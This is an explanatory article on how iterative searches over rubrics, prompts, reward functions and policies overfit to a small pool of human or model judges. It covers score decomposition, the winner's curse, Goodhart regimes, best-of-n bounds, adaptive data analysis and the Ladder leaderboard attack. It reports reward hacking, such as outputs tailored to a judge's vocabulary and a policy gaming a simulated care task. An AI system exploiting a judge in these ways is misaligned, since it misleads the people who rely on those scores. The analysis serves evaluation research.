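# Overfitting to a Small Pool of Evaluators in Iterative Search

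## What does it mean to overfit to a few evaluators?

Overfitting to evaluators is a failure that can occur when people improve an AI system by trial and selection. A developer makes several versions of something, has judges score them, keeps the best one and repeats the process from there. If the same few judges score every round, the surviving versions may be the ones that suit those judges, and the rising score then overstates how much anyone else would like the result. In statistics, a model overfits when it matches chance features of its training data and does worse on new data. Here, the judges' own tastes and mistakes correspond to those chance features.

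Suppose a team wants a chatbot to explain medical matters well but cannot write down exactly what "well" means. It drafts eight rubrics (lists of weighted criteria) and trains one copy of the chatbot on each. Three judges compare the copies' answers and pick a favourite. The team then writes eight variations on the winning copy's rubric and repeats the process. After thirty rounds, the judges have ruled on 240 rubrics. If one judge favours answers that end with a numbered plan and another distrusts any answer containing a statistic, rubrics that happen to reward plans and penalise statistics will win slightly more often than they deserve in each round. Patients may end up with a chatbot that always gives a numbered plan and never includes statistics.

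Each rubric here is a *candidate*, meaning something a search proposes and has scored. An *evaluator*, or judge, is a person, a language model or a learned scoring model whose verdict decides which candidates survive. The three judges together make up the *evaluator pool*. The pool is a sample of the *target population of evaluators*, the wider group the team actually wants to satisfy, which here is patients or perhaps physicians. A *held-out evaluator* is one whose verdicts never influence the search, so the team can use them to check its results. The search has overfitted to its pool to the extent that the pool's scores have risen more than the target population's would have.

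To check for this kind of overfitting, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained each model against a single judge and kept a panel of three models from different companies purely for evaluation. Such a check can also show that a gain holds up under an outside judge. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), a search over prompts gained 0.069 on twelve held-out tasks when scored by judges from the original model family, and 0.129 when scored by a judge from another company. Twelve tasks is a small sample, but the result shows that a gain measured by one family of judges is not necessarily spurious.

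### Searching over objectives, and over other things

The rubric example is an *objective search*, in which the candidates are objectives for an AI system and the judges see only the behaviour those objectives produce. The best-known early case is *Eureka* (2023), in which the language model GPT-4 wrote reward functions for simulated robots. A reward function is code that scores a learning system's performance at each step. GPT-4 proposed several, a robot trained on each, and GPT-4 then used the training statistics to revise the best one. The resulting rewards equalled or beat human-written ones on 15 of 20 dexterity tasks.

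Eureka chose its winners by a numerical measure of task success, which avoids a judge's personal preferences but misses many aspects of behavior. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) report that when the instruction was to push a package gently to its destination, Eureka's reward trained a simulated humanoid to throw it. Their successor system uses GPT-5 as a judge during the search. GPT-5 splits the instruction into subtasks, writes four or eight reward functions, watches videos of the robots trained on them, scores each subtask between 0 and 1, and rewrites the reward with the highest average. It repeats this for five rounds. A different model, GPT-4.1, then rated how well the finished robots followed their instructions. The new system scored 0.70 out of 1 on four humanoid tasks, against 0.47 for Eureka. GPT-4.1 was not used in the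 search, so it counts as a held-out evaluator, though OpenAI makes both models and they may well share biases.

The evaluators can also be people. In *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024), ten volunteers per round compared video clips of simulated driving and other tasks, and a new group ranked the final results. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) applies the same kind of search to written rules for a simulated society rather than to code, and scores them using the simulation instead of a panel.

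Searching over objectives takes a lot of compute because every candidate needs its own training run. One round of sixteen driving policies took Hazra and colleagues about fifty hours on sixteen high-end processors. This is probably one reason most of the evidence about overfitting to judges comes from less compute-intensive loops over prompts, policies and programs. That evidence applies to objectives by analogy, and only to the extent that the mechanism is the same.

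Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, sorts these other loops by what changes. In the simplest kind, selection, a model writes many answers to one question and the system returns the one the judge scores highest, so nothing needs to carry over to the next question. A second kind rewrites the prompt, so a trick that once earned a high score becomes a standing instruction for every later input. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a working system for finding defects in code, where a change of prompt raised the judge's pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% but did not change the system's precision at identifying defects. The pass rate rose because the explanations now used the judge's preferred vocabulary.

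The third kind trains the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, which satisfies the criterion "well-organized" whatever the content. An objective is one step further removed from the judges than any of these. They score only what the rubric leads to, not its wording, but whatever pleased them still ends up in the rule used to train the next system.

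### The parts of a score

To see which of a judge's peculiarities can do this, it helps to write a single score as a sum:

score = quality + shared bias + severity + judge-specific preference + noise

Quality is what the team wants. Shared bias is an error that most or all judges make in the same direction, such as mistaking length for thoroughness. Severity is one judge's tendency to score everything high or low. Judge-specific preference is one judge's liking for particular candidates beyond their quality, when other judges generally don't share it. Noise is whatever changes when the same judge scores the same thing again. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a coarser version with three terms (true reward, bias and noise) and counts growth in the bias term during training as reward hacking.

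In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured the size of most of these parts. Twelve language models scored 977 Brazilian student essays three times each. Differences between essays on the same exam question accounted for 56.7% of the variation in scores, severity for 16.7%, disagreement between judges about particular essays for 14.3%, and repeat noise for 7.8%. The small remainder was related to the exam questions.

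A judge's severity usually does little harm if every judge scores every candidate, because a harsh judge lowers all the scores together and the order stays the same. Wahi shows algebraically that adding a constant to the true reward doesn't change which candidate is best. The strictest and the most lenient model were 219 points apart on a scale of 1,000, yet they correlated about equally well with the human marks. Severity causes trouble when different candidates face different judges, or when the judge changes halfway. One model's newer version marked the same essays 133 points lower than its predecessor, so a team that upgraded its judge in round fifteen could see scores drop even if the candidates were no worse.

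A search overfits to a judge when it exploits preferences specific to that judge, which a larger public would not endorse. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, ran a simple keep-the-best loop on small programming tasks: twelve rounds of eight programs, scored half by visible tests and half by one judge, the large model Claude Opus 4.8. One task was to merge overlapping ranges of numbers. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed a hidden set of tests. They failed because they also merged ranges that do not touch. The judge identified the line responsible and praised it. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge, only 4 of 96 programs scored this high and failed the hidden tests. When asked to solve the task themselves, the large model succeeded once in three attempts and the small one succeeded every time. The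 misconception was specific to the large model, so a second judge would have exposed it.

A second opinion would have been less useful on another task in Gozel's loop, writing a duration parser, where neither model ever produced a correct one. A search can exploit an error that the judges share as easily as one that only one judge makes, and a held-out judge with the same error will confirm the false result. Sunkavalli's percentages don't show how common shared errors are, since the 56.7% includes everything the judges agree on, both merit and mistakes.

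Mahmoud and colleagues found that a weaker training judge gave undeserved credit about seven times as often as a strong one, but that the two made a nearly identical mix of mistakes, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. They also found that the rubric itself can cause errors. Strong judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while strong judges working without it preferred the model from before training.

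So a larger or fresher pool protects against one of these two errors far better than the other. Whether a preference is a shared bias or a peculiarity of the pool depends on the target population. For example, a preference for bullet points common to all language models is a shared bias if the pool and the target are both language models. If the target is patients, the same preference is a peculiarity of the pool, and adding more language models will not reduce it.

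The remaining source of error is noise. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which tested two OpenAI models as judges, reports that about 14 of every 100 comparisons have the wrong outcome when each is made once, and that a majority vote over 11 repeats cuts this to about 5. Noise inflates the winning candidate's score, since winners tend to be lucky as well as good. But a candidate's offspring don't inherit its luck, and the inflation shrinks when the team scores the winner again.

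Asking the same judge repeatedly reduces only the noise in that judge's scores. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026), scores varied about 13 times as much between judges as between repeat runs of one judge. A comparable calculation from Sunkavalli's figures, including differences in judges' severity, gives a ratio of about 4. In both cases, most of the variation comes from differences between judges, which repeat runs can't reduce.

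### A thousand prompts, three judges

An evaluation samples both test questions and judges. When teams doubt an evaluation, they often make it bigger, nearly always by adding questions. If three judges score a thousand questions, the sample of questions is large, but the sample of judges is still only three.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, worked out what this costs, using 350,000 judgments of AI systems on a scale from 0 to 5. The error in comparing systems has several parts. One comes from systems that do unusually well on particular questions, and it shrinks in proportion to the number of questions. Another comes from judges who favour particular systems. It shrinks in proportion to the number of judges, and the number of questions does not appear in it at all. Suppose a single judge could score infinitely many questions. The reliability of the result would then approach

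variation between systems ÷ (variation between systems + variation from judges favouring particular systems)

and stop there. For MT-Bench, a widely used set of conversation tasks, that ceiling came to 0.798 with six current models as the possible judges, just short of the conventional threshold of 0.8. Thirty questions and five judges reached the threshold. One judge could not, whatever the number of questions.

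The ceiling applies to judges who score answers. Anand found that when four judges instead said which of two answers was better, their disagreement about particular systems nearly vanished and the ceiling rose to 0.986. The order of the answers has to be balanced, because a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The three judges in the chatbot example do better because they compare answers rather than score them.

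How much better off is hard to say. Anand's comparison covered about a dozen systems of very unequal strength. The ceiling stayed above 0.95 without the oldest ones, but none of the systems had been selected by a search against those four judges. After thirty rounds of selection, the remaining candidates are closely related and differ little in quality, and they survived because these particular judges liked them. The smaller the differences in quality, the more a given amount of favouritism matters. When Anand restricted the marking experiment to ten leading models, differences between them accounted for only 1.9 to 4.2% of the variation in scores on three of the four question sets.

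All of these figures depend on which judges are admissible, a set Anand calls the judge universe. Adding an outdated model, a deliberately weak one and a duplicate to the six judges lowered the MT-Bench ceiling from 0.798 to 0.600. Anand considers a reliability figure undetermined unless the judge universe is stated.

Fitting a judge's taste is not overfitting when that judge is the whole target population. If a speechwriting assistant is meant for one politician, it has succeeded if it learns her dislike of semicolons. The search can still overfit to the few speeches she marked or to her mood that week.

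Most systems also serve people other than their evaluators, and optimising for the evaluators can improve such a system while making their scores less reliable. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) re-sorted the results of search engines from a public competition using Umbrela, a language-model judge of relevance. Human assessors found the re-sorted results better, so fitting the judge had improved them. But Umbrela now scored twelve of the systems above 0.95 out of 1, while the human assessments put them between 0.68 and 0.72. Umbrela's scores and the human assessments also differed on which of two systems was better in 18% of pairs, more than twice as often as before the re-sorting.

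## How does repeated selection turn judges' quirks into apparent progress?

When a team keeps the candidate with the highest score, it keeps whatever raised that score, and quality is only one of the things that can. Leaving shared bias aside for now, severity cancels when judge j scores both candidate a and candidate b, and the other parts of the score remain:

score(a, j) − score(b, j) = [quality(a) − quality(b)] + [preference(a, j) − preference(b, j)] + [difference in noise]

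Where different judges score different candidates, calibration can instead correct for how harshly each judge scores. When Sunkavalli calibrated the model judges against human-marked essays, a spurious 133-point decline shrank to almost nothing, but the judges still disagreed about particular essays.

Those disagreements and the noise shrink at different rates. Write P for the variance (the squared standard deviation) of judge-specific preference and N for the variance of noise. If k judges each give r verdicts on every candidate, the variance of the error in their average is

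P/k + N/(k × r)

Asking the same judge again reduces only the second term, while adding judges reduces both. Sunkavalli's model judges needed at most two calls to be consistent with themselves by the usual standard, but on three of four sets of English essays they were still less accurate than a second trained human.

Too few repeats can also harm a search. *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (2026) describes a search in which a language model rewrote the rules for a hostile player in a simulated game. With two simulation runs per candidate, the search found its most effective saboteur in generation 23, then regressed. The paper attributes this to noise combined with the language model's biases in rewriting rules, and recommends at least five runs.

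### Picking the best of a hundred

Suppose a team picks once from 100 candidates, taking the one a single judge scores highest. Each score is the candidate's quality plus the judge's preference for it, with no noise. Quality and preference are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 3.55 above the mean. Quality and preference contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average half of that lead, about 1.77, is true quality and the other half is the judge's taste.

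Adding judges lowers the winning score and raises the winner's quality. With three judges, the variance of the average preference falls to a third, and the winner scores 2.90 with a quality of 2.17. With twelve judges, the winner scores 2.61 with a quality of 2.41. A perfect judge would pick a candidate with a quality of 2.51.

The judge in this example need not be too generous on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that a decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment even if every estimate is unbiased. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, but the highest estimate is more likely to be too high.

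The disappointment is largest when the options are nearly equal, as with the candidates left late in a search. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a *Correction to* that paper, give figures for three options whose estimates have a standard error of 1. If the options are equally good, the winner falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. If their true values lie 1 apart, the shortfall is 0.54 and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. If they lie 3 apart, the shortfall is 0.07. The original paper had put the shortfall at 1 apart at 0.22, so the curse fades more slowly than that figure suggested.

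Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that shrinks each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand, and shrinks less reliable estimates more. In the example with one judge, that means halving every score, which corrects 3.55 to 1.77. This improves the team's forecast but leaves the order unchanged, so the same candidate wins. The team can make a better choice only with better information about the candidates.

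Having more candidates widens the gap between the winner's score and its quality. With one judge and 1,000 candidates, the winner scores 4.58 but has a quality of 2.29. The team gets a better winner than it would with fewer candidates, but overestimates its quality by more.

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, reports a real example from two searches over reward functions, each with twelve adjustable numbers, for agents that solve small puzzles with keys and doors. An algorithm called CMA-ES, which moves its guesses towards whatever has scored well so far, tried 120 candidates, and a random search tried another 120. Each candidate's score was its measured success in training, with three runs per task, so the errors came from noise rather than anyone's taste. When Metoyer retrained the top three from each search with ten fresh runs per task, all three CMA-ES finalists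 dropped, by 0.10 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best of them had led the best random candidate by 0.10 during the search, but that lead vanished after retraining.

Metoyer attributes the drop to a winner's curse, which is plausible but incomplete. The random search's finalists were also the best three of 120, so luck should have inflated their scores too, yet all three scores rose. The reason can't be determined from only six finalists.

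### Thirty rounds instead of one

Picking once gives a quirk one chance to matter, and a loop gives it another in every round.

In the medical chatbot example, three judges score eight new rubrics in each of thirty rounds. Assume that each variation changes quality, each judge's preference and each judge's noise by random amounts, all with a standard deviation of 1, and that the next generation inherits the changes in quality and preference in full. The highest of eight scores is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. In one round, the winner gains 1.10 in quality and 0.37 in the panel's preference, and another 0.37 of its score is luck. After thirty rounds, the gains add up to 33 in quality and 11 in preference. Luck still contributes only 0.37 to the final score because noise isn't inherited, even though it influenced each selection as much as preference did.

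This accumulation is also why teams use loops. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, rules produced by repeated selection scored 0.556, against 0.332 for rules that a language model wrote in one attempt. The evolved rules told agents to communicate very little, an idea missing from the one-attempt rules. A loop can find odd candidates that no one would write directly, and some of them are odd because they suit the judges.

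In the thirty-round arithmetic, every round adds as much as the last, which can't go on forever because a chatbot's answer has limited room. A numbered plan takes up space that an explanation could have used. A simple linear model captures this tradeoff.

We can describe each candidate's behaviour by a long list of features, such as length, hedging, accuracy and the number of statistics. The squares of a candidate's feature values add up to 1, so more of one feature means less of the others. Quality is a weighted sum of the features, and the squares of the true weights also add up to 1. Each judge's weights differ from the true ones, and the squares of these differences add up to D. For example, if there are 400 features and a judge is typically off by 0.1 on each, D is 4.

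When k judges average their scores, their independent deviations partly cancel and leave one with a squared length of D/k. The candidate with the highest possible panel score has its features in proportion to the panel's average weights. With many features, the deviations lie almost at right angles to the true weights, and the winning candidate reaches this share of the attainable quality:

1 ÷ √(1 + D/k)

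For D = 4 and three judges, that is 65%. The panel scores this candidate at √(1 + D/k) times the best possible candidate's true score, or 153%. Further rounds with the same judges can't close the gap, because the search has already found the candidate they score highest.

Now let all the judges have a further deviation in common, with squared length S. Averaging leaves it intact, and the share becomes

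1 ÷ √(1 + S + D/k)

| Judges | Panel's score for the winner (S = 0) | Quality reached (S = 0) | Quality reached (S = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 224% | 45% | 41% |
| 3 | 153% | 65% | 55% |
| 12 | 115% | 87% | 65% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 71% |

*Percentages of the best attainable quality, with D = 4.*

With this shared deviation, twelve judges achieve only what three achieve without it, and an unlimited number would still lose 29%.

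The value D = 4 is assumed for illustration. It means that a judge's peculiar preferences vary four times as much as quality does across randomly drawn candidates. In the hundred-candidate example, D was 1, and the same formula correctly gives 71%, 87% and 96% of 2.51 for one, three and twelve judges. The linear form is crude but close to what some objective searches use. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of methods in which language models write reward functions, found that most of the rewards were weighted sums and that later rounds mainly tuned the weights.

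### When quality keeps rising, stalls or falls

So far every winner has been better than an average candidate, although the judges' scores exaggerated the progress. Whether selection continues to produce real progress depends on how the judges' errors relate to quality. The constant error that Wahi considers, for example, never changes which candidate wins, so repeated selection cannot make it harmful.

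*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) draws the same distinction for searches over the settings of machine-learning programs, where a validation data set serves as the judge. It separates the gap between the winner's validation error and its true error from overtuning, which is how much higher the current winner's true error is than the lowest true error among earlier winners. Overtuning requires such a gap, but a gap doesn't always lead to overtuning. Among searches that found some real improvement along the way, about 60% showed no overtuning, and about 10% ended with settings worse than the first ones tried.

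**Quality rises more slowly than the score** when quality and error both follow bell curves and are not strongly opposed. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out how much of a very high score is quality. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) The share is

(variance of quality + C) ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error + 2C)

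where C is the covariance between quality and error, which is positive if judges tend to overrate good candidates and negative if they tend to underrate them. With C = 0 and equal variances the share is one half, as in the hundred-candidate example. It becomes negative only if the errors vary more than quality does and run strongly against it. That could happen with a judge who rewards confidence in a field where the best answers are hedged.

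Majka and El-Mhamdi call the ordinary case benign, but in that case the correlation between score and quality still approaches zero among the top candidates. In the example with one judge, the correlation is 0.71 across all candidates and about 0.3 among those that score above 3.5. The finalists are good as a group, but the judge's scores are a poor guide to which of them is best.

Quality stalls when large errors are much more common than large differences in quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get bigger. A reward model's errors have a heavy tail if, for example, it scores some odd string of characters far above any real answer. If quality has a light tail and is independent of the error, an extreme score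 most likely results from an extreme error, and further selection finds bigger errors rather than better candidates. This matters more for reward models, whose scores often have no upper limit, than for a person marking from 0 to 5.

**Quality falls** when high scores go with low quality. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, quality has a light tail, errors have a heavy one, and the biggest errors tend to occur on the worst candidates. Expected quality then shrinks towards zero as the required score rises. In one version, doubling the required score cuts expected quality to a quarter.

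Errors need not be huge to have this effect. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) analysed best-of-n, which picks the answer the judge scores highest out of n. The effect of increasing n depends on how quality changes with the judge's score at the bottom and top of the ranking of all possible answers. If quality rises with score at the bottom but falls at the very top, increasing n first improves the result and then harms it. If quality rises at both ends, increasing n keeps helping, and if quality falls at both ends, increasing n hurts from the start. If quality falls at the bottom and rises at the top, the result gets worse and then recovers.

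Looking only at the two ends can mislead, because quality may drop and recover in between. Suppose that, when answers are ranked by the judge's score, quality rises from 0.45 to 0.55 across the lowest 80%, is 0 between the 80th and 99th percentiles, and rises from 0.9 to 1 across the top 1%. Quality rises at both ends, so the rule predicts steady improvement. But a random answer has an average quality of 0.41, while the judge's top pick averages 0.15 from ten answers and almost 1 from a thousand. A team that tested only ten samples would wrongly conclude that its judge was useless.

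*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows the rise and fall in practice. In best-of-n on grade-school maths problems, accuracy climbs and then drops as n grows. The linear model can produce the same pattern if the search starts from a good candidate. With D = 4 and three judges again, suppose the starting candidate already has 80% of the attainable quality and its remaining features are unrelated to the judges' deviations. As the search climbs the panel's score by the steepest route, quality rises to 85% and then falls to 65%, while the score rises from 80% to 118% and then 153%. A search that starts from a random candidate gains quality for nearly the whole climb, so the same panel can help a team with a poor first draft and harm a team with a good one.

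Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in small simulated worlds on rewards that blended the true reward with a random one. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell as they optimised harder. That figure depends on which worlds and blends they sampled, so it doesn't estimate how often such falls happen in searches with human or model judges. It does show that optimising for a flawed target often doesn't cause this kind of fall.

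They explain this geometrically. The possible policies (ways of behaving) form a many-sided solid, a reward is a direction, and training moves the agent to the corner furthest in that direction. If the flawed reward is at a small angle to the true one, the same corner may still be furthest, and the agent loses nothing. Loss occurs when the angle is large enough that a different corner is furthest. In the linear model with D = 4, the panel's weights are at an angle of 63° to the true ones for one judge, 49° for three and 30° for twelve. The candidates in that model form a smooth sphere, so every degree of error causes some loss. A search over a short list of distinct options can tolerate a small error without loss.

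### Selecting, rewriting and retraining

The problem depends on both the judges' errors and which candidates the search can reach. The three kinds of loop that Wahi compares (selecting among answers, rewriting the prompt and training the weights) differ in which candidates they can reach.

Selection has a firm limit. Best-of-n can return only answers that the model would have written anyway, and it can make any one of them at most n times as likely. The usual measure of how far this moves a model's behaviour is the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions of answers are identical and grows as they differ. Many papers gave the divergence of best-of-n as exactly

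log n − (n − 1)/n

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula is an upper bound and that the true value can be far lower. If a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, however large n is. The formula is nearly exact when every answer is so unlikely that the model almost never repeats one.

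The bound on the divergence is 0.19 for the best of two answers, 1.20 for the best of eight and 3.62 for the best of a hundred. Wahi shows that if the judge's errors all lie within a range of width M, a divergence of d can change the average error by at most M × √(d/2). This limit is 0.31 M for the best of two and 0.78 M for the best of eight. From about twenty answers on, it exceeds M and is no longer informative.

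Prompt rewriting has no comparable limit. A team can cap the prompt's length or the number of edits, but one added line can change behaviour on every input, and a long addition may change very little. However, people can read the prompt and may notice an instruction that only raises the judge's score. Training the weights can make behaviour common across inputs even if the original model almost never showed it. Developers often use a KL divergence penalty to limit the change in behaviour directly, but they can't find a quirk by reading the weights.

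A method that moves a model only slightly can produce a larger overestimate than one that moves it much further. Wahi gives a small example with three possible answers, one of which the judge overrates. One method can move a distance of 0.280 from the original model and another only 0.013. The second ends up with the larger overestimate, 0.40 against 0.33, because it moves towards the overrated answer while the first moves away from it.

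A larger calculation by Wahi compares idealised versions of the three methods on five possible answers with known quality. The original model's average quality is 0.31. When the judge overrates two poor answers that the model rarely gives, best-of-n raises quality to 0.68 at eight samples. With thousands of samples, however, it nearly always returns the worse of these two answers, and quality falls to 0.10. Idealised weight training peaks at 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. Idealised prompt rewriting, which can shift probabilities in only one restricted way, ends at 0.60, the highest final quality of the three.

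A second judge overrates a useless answer that the model already gives half the time. The restricted method gives no protection against this error, and its quality drops to 0.04. Best-of-n and the stand-in for weight training also get worse from the start. These are calculations on made-up distributions, not experiments with language models, but they rule out a general ranking of the methods by safety, because rare errors mainly affect methods that search widely, while common errors can affect any method.

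### When the winner is itself an objective

In an objective search, an inner loop of training fits a system's behaviour to each objective, while an outer loop of selection fits the objective to the judges. After the search, the team usually trains a system on the winning objective once more. If the judges favour numbered plans, selection builds that error into the objective, and the final training then reinforces it by pushing the system as hard as it can towards numbered plans.

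The final training run may also optimize the chosen objective further than any run the judges saw. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a critique of how researchers write rewards for self-driving cars, suggests that designers probably train for longer on their final reward than on the ones they try along the way. In the linear model, suppose the search has settled on the average weights of three judges with D = 4, and the team applies them to a system that starts at 80% of the attainable quality. A short training run raises quality to 85%, so the objective looks good, and at that point it is good. A full run with the same objective lowers quality to 65%. Asking the same three judges again would not reveal the loss, because their scores keep rising.

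There is evidence that people overfit objectives this way without automated search. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, observed experts designing rewards by trial and error and found signs that the rewards were overfitted. The experts also tended to judge each step on its own, whereas training maximises the total reward over all steps. For example, a reward for every second spent near a goal can seem sensible step by step, but a system that maximises the total may hover beside the goal and never finish.

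In automated search, errors in the evaluator can pass through the objective into behaviour. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* checked 67 trained policies for simulated humanoids that were supposed to walk or crawl. Nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the human raters found all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, both from the research team, but frantic flailing is easy to recognise as unnatural. In a simulated care task, a policy that scored well at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

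Retraining can also expose errors that no judge had a chance to see. Metoyer's search produced a reward that gives an agent credit for satisfying four "needs", such as seeing a new view or picking something up. Metoyer then retrained agents with this reward in one of the original puzzles, after adding a free action that satisfied all the needs at once. Average success over training fell from 0.829 to 0.136, which was worse than training without the searched reward. Metoyer had predicted the drop from the reward's weights before running the test. Without the free action, agents trained with the same reward had done better than agents trained on the task alone, even on a puzzle not used in the search.

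## How often can the same pool be consulted before its scores mislead?

Each verdict helps a search choose a winner and also reveals something about the judges. Statisticians study the same problem, with a data set in place of the judges, as adaptive data analysis, in which an analyst queries one data set many times and chooses each query based on earlier answers. The theory gives rates for how fast the answers can become wrong, although applying those rates to judges takes an extra step.

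### Fixed questions and adaptive ones

In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) consider an analyst who asks questions about an unknown population and someone who answers them using a sample of n independent observations. Each question is a rule that gives every member of the population a value between 0 and 1, and the correct answer is the average over the whole population. An image classifier's accuracy is one such average, where an image counts as 1 if the classifier labels it correctly and 0 otherwise. Each answer must be within a chosen tolerance of the correct one, and the obvious method is to report the average over the sample.

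This works extremely well if the analyst fixes all k questions before anyone collects the sample. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of n independent values is likely to stray from the truth. Adding up the chances of failure for all k questions (a step called the union bound) gives

probability that some answer is off by more than e ≤ 2k × exp(−2e²n)

With 1,000 observations, the 95% margin of error is 0.043 for a single question, 0.064 for a hundred questions at once, and 0.094 for a million. For a fixed margin, the number of questions a sample can cover grows exponentially with its size. At a margin of 0.1, a sample of 1,000 covers about 12 million questions, and a sample of 2,000 covers about 6 quadrillion.

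Hoeffding's inequality applies only to questions that don't depend on the sample. Suppose an analyst has learned who is in the sample and asks what share of the population those people make up. The sample average is 1, but the true answer is close to 0. An analyst who chooses questions after seeing earlier answers can gradually move towards this extreme.

Some series of questions are more adaptive than others. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) calls a series r-round adaptive if it can be split into r batches so that each question depends only on answers from earlier batches. The medical chatbot search has eight new rubrics in each of 30 rounds, so its 240 questions are 30-round adaptive.

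### Scoring 60% on coin flips

Two rounds are enough to make a pool's scores misleading. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on the leaderboards of machine-learning competitions, where contestants predict hidden labels and see what share they got right. A slightly stronger version is easy to work through by hand.

Suppose a coin flip decided each of 1,000 hidden labels, so nobody can predict them better than 50% of the time. A contestant submits 100 lists of random guesses. Each list gets about 500 labels right, with a standard deviation of about 16. Whenever a list scores below half, the contestant reverses every guess in it, which turns a score of 48% into 52%. The average list is now right on 51.26% of the labels. The contestant then makes a final list by taking the majority guess for each label across the 100 lists.

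On any one label, about 51.26 of the 100 votes are correct on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The majority is therefore correct about 60% of the time, so the final list scores about 60% on the leaderboard, though it would score 50% on 1,000 fresh coin flips.

The same steps give the general rate for k lists and n labels:

1. A random list's score has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). After the reversals, the average list is above one half by √(2/π) times that, or 1/√(2πn).
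2. Over k lists, the correct guess leads by k/√(2πn) votes beyond an even split, against a standard deviation of √k/2. The lead is therefore √(2k/(πn)) standard deviations.
3. For small leads, the bell curve turns this into a probability of being right of about

1/2 + (1/π) × √(k/n)

With k = 100 and n = 1,000, this is 60%. The second step treats the votes on a label as independent. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) justified this in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* by proving that, once the scores are known, each list's guess on a label is correct with probability equal to its score, independently of the other lists.

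Combining the lists inflates the score much faster than picking the best one does.

| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote after reversals | Either one on fresh labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% | 50% |

*Expected scores with 1,000 coin-flip labels.*

The best single list comes from a set that the contestant fixed in advance, so its score inflates only as √(log k / n). The majority vote depends on the scores, and its score inflates as √(k/n).

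Blum and Hardt's own version discards the lists that score below half, which would give about 57% here. They proved that it achieves the √(k/n) rate even if the leaderboard rounds its scores, provided the rounding error is at most 1/√n. They also simulated it on 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which counted towards the leaderboard. The leaderboard score kept improving with more submissions, but the final list did no better than guessing on the other 8,000. Feldman and colleagues weight each list according to its score. With two labels, as in my example, this automatically reverses the bad lists and raises 60% to about 62%.

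*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) compares the attack to selective ensembling, in which a well-meaning team combines the predictions of the models that tested best. But reused benchmarks have remained far more reliable in practice than this rate would suggest.

### How noise makes more questions safe

After k scores on n labels, no analyst can push the error of plain sample averages much above √(k/n). *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a simple argument that leads to this limit. If all the answers so far fit in b bits, they can have led the analyst to at most 2^b different next questions. The union bound covers all of these at once, as if the analyst had fixed them in advance. Each score takes about log₂ n bits, so k scores give an error margin of about √(k log n / n), which matches the error from the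 attack apart from the logarithm. Plain averages can therefore become useless after roughly n adaptive questions.

The holder of the sample can reliably answer many more questions by adding random noise to each answer. This works through differential privacy, a standard that computer scientists developed to protect people whose records are in a database. A procedure is differentially private if replacing any one record changes the probability of every possible output by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is small. Anything an analyst computes from private answers is also private, including the choice of the next question.

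Dwork and colleagues showed in the first of their two papers that differential privacy implies generalisation, meaning that what holds in the sample also holds in the population. A simple version of the argument compares two runs:

1. In the first run, person x is in the sample, and the analyst arrives at some final question.
2. In the second run, a random stranger replaces x. By privacy, the probability of arriving at any particular question changes by at most a factor of e^ε.
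3. In the second run the question has nothing to do with x, so its expected value for x equals its expected average over the population.
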